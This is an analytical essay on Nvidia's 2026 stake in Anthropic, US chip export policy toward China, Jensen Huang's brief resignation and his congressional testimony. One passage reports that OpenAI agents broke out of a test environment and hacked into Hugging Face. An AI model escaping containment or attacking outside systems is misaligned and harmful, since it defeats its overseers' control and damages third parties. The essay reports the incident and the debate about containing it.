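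The investment went ahead in a slightly different form. Nvidia bought its shares in a private sale that took place alongside the IPO, in which seven of Anthropic's suppliers spent $26 billion at the public price. Nvidia paid $10.0 billion:

120,481,927 shares × $83 ≈ $10.0 billion.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both sales had closed. The public offering came to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion, so Nvidia supplied roughly a twelfth of what investors paid in the two sales.

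At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That figure includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and Amazon. The shares that existed after the two sales were worth about $1.10 trillion, and Nvidia's purchase was 0.91% of them. In May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion.

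It is less clear whether this was the $10 billion Nvidia had promised a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors connects the two but says the link is its own inference. In September, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described the earlier commitment as separate. Anthropic explained in its prospectus how some other purchases related to earlier agreements. For instance, Google was exercising an option, and the chipmaker AMD was meeting part of a commitment it had made in July. Cape Fear Advisors quotes no such explanation for Nvidia.

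Huang spoke in April as though Nvidia was already an investor, which suggests that it had paid something by then. If so, at least part of the November purchase went beyond Nvidia's original commitment, because that purchase alone equaled the commitment's $10 billion maximum. Based on the publicly announced deals, Nvidia has invested at least $10 billion, and as much as $20 billion if it also paid the original commitment in full.

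### What the shares give Nvidia

Nvidia got no say in how Anthropic is run. The suppliers received Class N shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares carry the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no vote. Votes would have given Nvidia little influence anyway, because a company belonging to Amodei and the other co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the board.

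Nvidia can't vote to replace Amodei or to change what Anthropic tells Congress about China. It could sell its shares, but selling a stake of about 1% wouldn't do much damage. It has more leverage as a supplier, because Anthropic relies heavily on Nvidia's chips and has struggled to get enough computing capacity. Huang told Patel that Nvidia fills orders on a first in, first out basis, with some adjustment for customers whose data centres aren't ready. If so, a customer wouldn't lose its place in the queue for criticising Huang.

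### Huang's regret

Patel asked Huang why Anthropic ran so much of its work on other companies' chips. Huang said that Google and Amazon had made huge early investments in Anthropic, which used their compute in return, and that Nvidia hadn't been in a position to do the same. He blamed himself for assuming that AI laboratories could raise money from venture capitalists like any other start-up, when no venture capitalist would put $5 billion or $10 billion into one.

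"I'm not going to make that same mistake again," Huang said. He said he was now "delighted to be an investor" and called Anthropic's existence "great for the world".

The mistake was expensive for Nvidia. Amazon holds notes, a kind of loan, with a face value of $6.2 billion that it can convert into Anthropic shares at about $3.37 each, and Nvidia paid almost 25 times that price per share. At the IPO price, the shares Amazon can get for its notes were worth about $152.8 billion.

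Huang's account also shows that the money was meant to secure a customer, since he regretted losing one at least as much as losing a profitable investment. Critics call this circular financing, because a chipmaker that funds its customers is partly paying for its own sales. In this case, Nvidia gives Anthropic money, Anthropic rents capacity on Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to provide it. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent that sum on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier. The total excludes the November purchase, which came later. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that these investments leave Nvidia "double exposed", since a slump in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and its investments.

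Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't pick winners. "When I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them," he said. His reason was that Nvidia itself had started as one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design he called "precisely wrong", and anyone picking winners would have ranked it near the bottom.

Nvidia has largely kept to this. Three days before the Reuters report, the French AI developer Mistral closed a €3 billion funding round in which Nvidia took part. Stanciuc noted that $10 billion for Anthropic would exceed Mistral's entire round, and took this as a measure of how Nvidia ranks the two companies. But $10 billion bought less than 1% of Anthropic and would have bought close to half of Mistral, so the gap mostly reflects how much bigger Anthropic is.

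Nvidia's support for OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, is better evidence of favouritism. Huang described an investment of around $30 billion. In August, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware almost exclusively. Huang had told Patel that OpenAI was "vastly Nvidia", meaning it ran mostly on Nvidia chips. Nvidia invests in all the leading laboratories, but it seems to give the most support to those that commit to its hardware.

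### A customer of Nvidia's competitors

Anthropic has also made large commitments to hardware other than Nvidia's. In April 2026 it said it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud service and use more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It also agreed with Google and the chip designer Broadcom to add several gigawatts of Google's TPUs, and it was forming a team to design its own chips. The 2025 announcement with Nvidia described Amazon as Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

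When Huang told Patel that Anthropic was an exception, he was trying to show that Nvidia had no general problem with customers leaving. But he credited Anthropic with all the growth in TPUs and Trainium, which would make it his competitors' most important customer. He was presumably exaggerating, since Google runs its own models on TPUs.

Nvidia therefore sells chips to Anthropic, owns part of it, and competes with the companies that supply the rest of its chips. Those competitors own far more of Anthropic than Nvidia does. After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the shares and Google 13.4%. Both also buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and Google's Gemini models compete with Claude.

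TechCrunch reported in a headline from Davos that Amodei had stunned the meeting by criticising Nvidia, which had just promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. Few chief executives compare a backer's exports to nuclear proliferation, but investors don't have to share management's view of China. They invest for expected profits and, in Nvidia's case, for chip orders. Google invests billions in Anthropic even though Anthropic tries to take its customers. Amodei was criticising a government decision to allow certain sales, and he could still want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible to everyone else, especially Anthropic.

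### What each company gains from sales to China

Huang had estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $463 billion a year at that rate. Full access to China might therefore add about a tenth to its sales, though Nvidia has grown very quickly without it. The company's forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from sales of AI data-centre computing hardware in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

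The H200 licences were worth much less than full access. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips to China were under 1% of its data centre revenue, which means less than $890 million. Nvidia also had to absorb the 25% tariff, because it couldn't pass any of it on to Chinese customers. (Its accounts show $7.9 billion from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong that quarter, but this covers all its products, and the goods may have gone to other countries.)

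Huang's larger commercial worry was who would set the standard. Nvidia told investors much the same thing in its August filing, writing that demand for open-source models helps sell its products, and that people running those models mainly on competitors' hardware "could reduce demand for our offerings". Huang had described the same prospect to Patel as a horrible outcome for the nation. The filing suggests that he believed in the risk, since companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. It also shows that the risk to Nvidia is real whether or not the United States faces one.

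Owning part of Anthropic does little to change Nvidia's interests here. Huang had complained that the controls sacrificed the chip layer for the model layer, but Nvidia's shares now give it a little of the model layer's benefit. If keeping chips from Chinese developers made Anthropic 10% more valuable, its existing shares would gain about $110 billion, and Nvidia's 0.91% would gain about $1 billion. Nvidia would need fifty such gains to match one year of the Chinese sales Huang had in mind.

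Anthropic's gains from the controls are harder to estimate. Its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers offer cheaper models but are short of compute, so prolonging that shortage protects some of Anthropic's revenue. The controls may also leave more chips for Anthropic to buy, since Nvidia said in August that it faced supply constraints. This benefit is probably small for now, because China could buy only older chips, while Anthropic had ordered Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

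The controls have drawbacks for Anthropic too. Arguing for them antagonises a major supplier. And if Anthropic tells Washington that AI is too dangerous to export, it can't be sure the restrictions will stop at chips, because in June 2026 the US government used its export control powers against two of Anthropic's own models.

### Money and arguments

Amodei attributed the sales to the money at stake, and Nvidia accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Both accusations of self-interest could be true without settling whether the chips should be sold. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, Huang's case for the sales and Amodei's case against them would both fail, and the government would still have to decide whether to allow the sales.

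A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, and many of the claims in this dispute can be checked. Researchers can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, and their estimates don't depend on Huang's interest in selling chips. Amodei predicts that China will eventually build its own chips whatever America does. That is a claim about Chinese policy, so Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence for it than Anthropic's financial accounts.

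Motives matter more when listeners have to take a speaker's word. A sensible listener would therefore discount Amodei's statement that Anthropic almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model, because only Anthropic knows which deals it lost. They would also discount Huang's assurance that the benefits of the chip sales outweighed the risks.

The investment doesn't seem to have changed either man's position. Amodei wanted H20 sales to China banned in January 2025, ten months before Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic, and he opposed H200 sales just as firmly afterwards. Huang argued for selling to China both before and after the investment. The money therefore probably didn't buy either man's agreement or silence. Their consistency doesn't show whether they spoke from conviction or self-interest, because Nvidia would have profited from the sales, and Anthropic from the controls, with or without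 the deal.

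## Chip sales and the two men's positions, May to December 2026

When Huang argued with Patel in April, the US government had been willing to consider H200 licences for three months, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips to China. Deliveries began that summer and stopped in the autumn. By December, Congress was questioning Huang under oath about chips that had reached China without a licence.

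### H200 sales in practice

In May, Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump, and the US government approved H200 licences for selected Chinese customers, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Huang was still saying, as he had to Patel, that China could manage without American chips, which supported his argument that the controls protected nothing. Nvidia's forecast at the time included no sales to China.

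Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Washington had approved up to 100,000 chips for each Chinese company, but ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to unnamed sources in ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Several other companies expected similar amounts soon. Since Washington had already approved more, Beijing was probably causing the delay. Chinese customs officials had turned the H200 away in January, and by August the government seemed to be letting it in gradually.

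Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was about 2% of the company's data centre revenue, which was $107.6 billion according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and then also its interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) has her words in Chinese). The American approvals still stood. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, says the board recognises that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".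 His statement could refer to Beijing, Washington or both.

Revenue doesn't give the number of chips, but it allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's sales to China in the previous quarter were less than $890 million, so the two quarters together came to at most about $3.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for the B300, a newer and faster chip, so the H200 probably cost less than that. If it cost between $20,000 and $40,000, Nvidia sold at most

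$3.3 billion ÷ $20,000 = 165,000 chips

at the lower price, or about 82,000 at the higher one. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this is about as much compute as one or two data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger. It would have added 3% to 6% to the total that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025.

Nvidia sold too few H200s to test either man's forecast much. Amodei's argument is about millions of chips, and Huang wanted a market worth $50 billion a year. Even Nvidia's best quarter of H200 sales came to less than $10 billion at an annual rate.

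### The blacklisted university

One reported sale was small but embarrassing. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese institution with military links that the US government blacklisted in 2001, bought two H200s and rented access to more. Reuters reported the purchase, and Croucher (2026) discusses it in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*.

Two H200s are useless for training a leading model. The rented chips could matter more, depending on how many there were.

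The purchase is better evidence about enforcement. The January rule bars sales to military users and relies heavily on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. If the two chips came from a licensed shipment, that screening failed within months of the first deliveries. If smugglers supplied them, the chips bypassed licensing, so its conditions weren't what failed. Either way, the purchase is hard to reconcile with Huang's assurance to Fareed Zakaria that China's military didn't need Nvidia's chips, because a university with military ties wanted them enough to get around a 25-year-old ban.

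### Bills in Congress and the rules in December 2026

Congress had still not passed the restrictions that many of its members wanted. Mast's AI Overwatch Act had cleared his committee in January by 42 votes to 2. On 4 December, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, were still urging Congress to "pass export control legislation before the end of the year", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.)

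The January rule therefore still decided what Nvidia could sell. In early December 2026 the position was roughly this:

- **H200 and similar chips:** the Commerce Department could license sales to China case by case, but not to blacklisted or military buyers. Nvidia had stopped shipping them anyway.
- **Blackwell and Vera Rubin:** Nvidia could not legally sell these to China.
- **Chips rented abroad:** the administration had moved in November to require a licence before overseas data centres could rent advanced chips to Chinese companies.

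The November measure went against Huang's advice, and for Chinese developers it may matter more than the H200 licences did. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, several times the number of H200s that Nvidia could have delivered.

Support for tighter controls was strong in the Senate too. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His committee is one of the two that could block individual licences under Mast's bill. But Trump had approved the H200 sales himself and publicly supported Huang, so he was likely to oppose a bill that took the decision away from him.

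### Huang and Amodei from July to September

Over the summer, Huang argued more against fear of AI than for chip sales. In July, he told Axios it was "complete nonsense" to say AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He advised policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives, and said some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". He didn't name Anthropic. If he meant Amodei's jobs forecast, he exaggerated it, because Amodei had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

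That same week, the White House's top science official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said the company had probably used Nvidia chips to do it. In April, Huang had hoped that Chinese developers would keep building their models on American hardware, and the administration was now objecting to an apparent case of this. Building Chinese models on American chips is good for Nvidia's platform, but it also helps Chinese companies catch up with American ones, the trade-off Patel had tried to get Huang to discuss.

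On 12 September, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Croucher reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day. Amodei's call fits with what he had said about chips, although it sounds like a reversal of what he had said in Davos about slowing down. He had always said that democracies could use an American lead to be careful, and a slowdown would be one way to do that.

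It also makes the chip dispute matter more to him. If American companies slow down while China buys more compute, both changes shrink the American lead. Someone who wants a slowdown therefore has an extra reason to oppose the sales, or else to seek an agreement that includes China, which Amodei thought would be very hard to enforce.

In an episode of Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast published on 23 September, Huang responded to the labs' warnings. Much of the conversation was about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," Huang said (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He added that if the labs really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

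Taken literally, this goes further than Amodei's call. But Huang didn't think the condition was true. He saw the escape as two engineering problems, isolating the agents properly and telling them which methods were off limits. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable, and he expected the labs to reverse that split. He also backed outside safety auditors.

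Klein brought up a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying nobody was forcing the labs to release untested products. He called fears about human extinction a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science", as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

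Huang relied mainly on the law to deter companies from releasing unsafe products, since those that do face civil and possibly criminal liability. Liability is a much weaker threat to a laboratory in China than to OpenAI, so it offers little reassurance about what a Chinese buyer might do with Nvidia's chips.

### The White House lunch

The two men met at the White House on 29 September, at a lunch Trump held for technology executives. Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, and The Next Web repeated it without verifying it (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

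The exchange reportedly came just after the executives had agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted the statement, and Huang had helped win the AI labs' support for it. The two men agreed on the statement but disagreed about how frightened the public should be, and their reported exchange did not concern chips.

Huang was also leading a campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", which Trump made the executive branch's preferred term that day. Huang evidently meant the name as praise, but it was an odd choice for someone who thought the public was too frightened, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for the technology they fear most.

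Neither man seems to have changed his mind about selling chips to China. Amodei's call in September was about the speed of AI development, and neither Croucher's account of it nor Stan's account of the lunch describes him softening his position on exports. Huang was still arguing against tighter controls in December, when he had much more reason to be cautious.

### Huang's resignation and return

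On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Kress became interim chief executive and Jones the company's first chair. Huang left amid reports about his private life, including a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former chief executive of the Singaporean company Megaspeed. US officials reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Croucher reports that the board had said it had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised".

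He was gone for eleven days. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia said it was confident, based on views senior US officials had given the board, that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors would continue their investigation. The board had also set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security, and the company was looking for its first chief compliance officer.

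According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump called Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. Those officials presumably know things the public doesn't, but they serve an administration that had approved the H200 sales and sided with Huang, which makes their reassurance less independent than it might look.

Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments during those eleven days. The timing is weak evidence that the company dropped Huang's policy as soon as he left, because Nvidia had been leaving China out of its forecasts since at least May, while he was still in charge.

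### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed matters to the chip dispute because it bought Nvidia's chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. Renting to them from abroad was a legal way around the export limits. Investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had illegally moved restricted chips into China, which the company denies.

Singapore's government announced on 12 November that its own inquiry, which concerned suspected false declarations and not espionage, had found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang. It barred her from returning to Singapore because she had misled the police about her role at the company. The American suspicion about her comes from an intelligence memo, first reported by The New York Times, that suggested China may have recruited her. The Trump administration was investigating and, as of mid-November, had not reached that conclusion. Beijing called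 the claims a smear.

In late November, Blackwell chips turned up at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the report is right, somebody diverted the chips, but it doesn't follow that Megaspeed did or that Nvidia knew.

In 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls to ask about the Megaspeed investigation and whether Washington had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Nvidia says Teter didn't know about the relationship. When House investigators asked him on 2 December whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top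 Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions from two House committees for more than eleven hours on 1 December, behind closed doors and under oath. He had published a five-page statement beforehand. Stanciuc reports that Huang wrote in it that he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control. He denied that the company had supplied restricted chips to buyers it thought were passing them on to China, and wrote that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not done so either. He also wrote that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, that the government had never warned him about her, and that he did not think he had given her confidential information.

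The statement also argued against tighter chip controls. *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) sums up the statement's aims as securing a future for open models and keeping CUDA relevant, two of Huang's main themes with Patel. Huang had also told Patel that America should always have the best chips and the most of them, so the line quoted in Stanciuc's headline, "national security must set the boundaries", was less of a concession than it sounds. He and his critics still disagreed about where the boundaries should be.

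Huang did change his position on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the House interview he said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

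Some senators accused Huang of lying about chip sales in China (CBS News, 2026, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, partly blamed the government and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

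In the 253-page House transcript, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times by the committees' count, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). He couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped selling to it, and he said Teter was responsible for compliance. The committees, which wanted a new law, chose which answers to publicise. A chief executive might reasonably not remember one customer's orders, though Megaspeed had been under investigation for some time.

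### Huang's credibility and his April arguments

Huang's answers about the Chinese military were the most relevant to the April dispute. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said he wasn't aware that it used Nvidia chips, wasn't familiar with the military uses of his technology, and would defer to the government on such matters. Yet he had spent years giving assurances on this subject. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he was previously certain China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons.

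Huang had told Patel in April that America would gain more from the sales than it lost. If he knew little about the military side in December, he presumably knew no more in April, so his judgement deserves less weight. But that doesn't show how large the military danger is.

Huang's other April arguments did not depend on his word. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output do not depend on whether he remembers Megaspeed's orders, and CUDA is as hard to leave as it was in April. Even if investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips and that Nvidia should have noticed, they will have shown only that Nvidia was careless about the existing rules. Congress would still have to decide whether stricter rules are wise.

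The evidence of smuggling also helps both sides. It supports the view that controls leak and are therefore less useful than their defenders hope. But people don't pay smugglers for something they can easily get at home, and Croucher reads the smuggling as a tacit admission by Beijing that it is behind. Smuggling also complicates Huang's position, because smuggled chips run CUDA too, so some Chinese developers have stayed on the American tech stack without Nvidia's permission.

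The brief period of legal sales also did not test Huang's prediction that selling would keep China on American technology. Developers take years to settle on a platform, and the H200s arrived in small numbers for a few months. If Beijing ended the sales by making them impractical, that supports Mowshowitz's argument that China will accept Nvidia's chips only when they do Huawei no harm. If Nvidia ended them in response to anger in Washington, the halt is almost no evidence about China.

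The stronger new evidence concerned the pace of AI progress, not Huang's conduct. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models, measured on the company's internal index, had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. Croucher argues that this makes every diverted chip more valuable and H200 sales harder to justify, since automated researchers need chips to run on. Amodei had predicted in the DeepSeek essay that AI would help build better AI and so extend a lead. Huang has to answer that point to justify the sales, and he didn't do so when he spoke to Patel.
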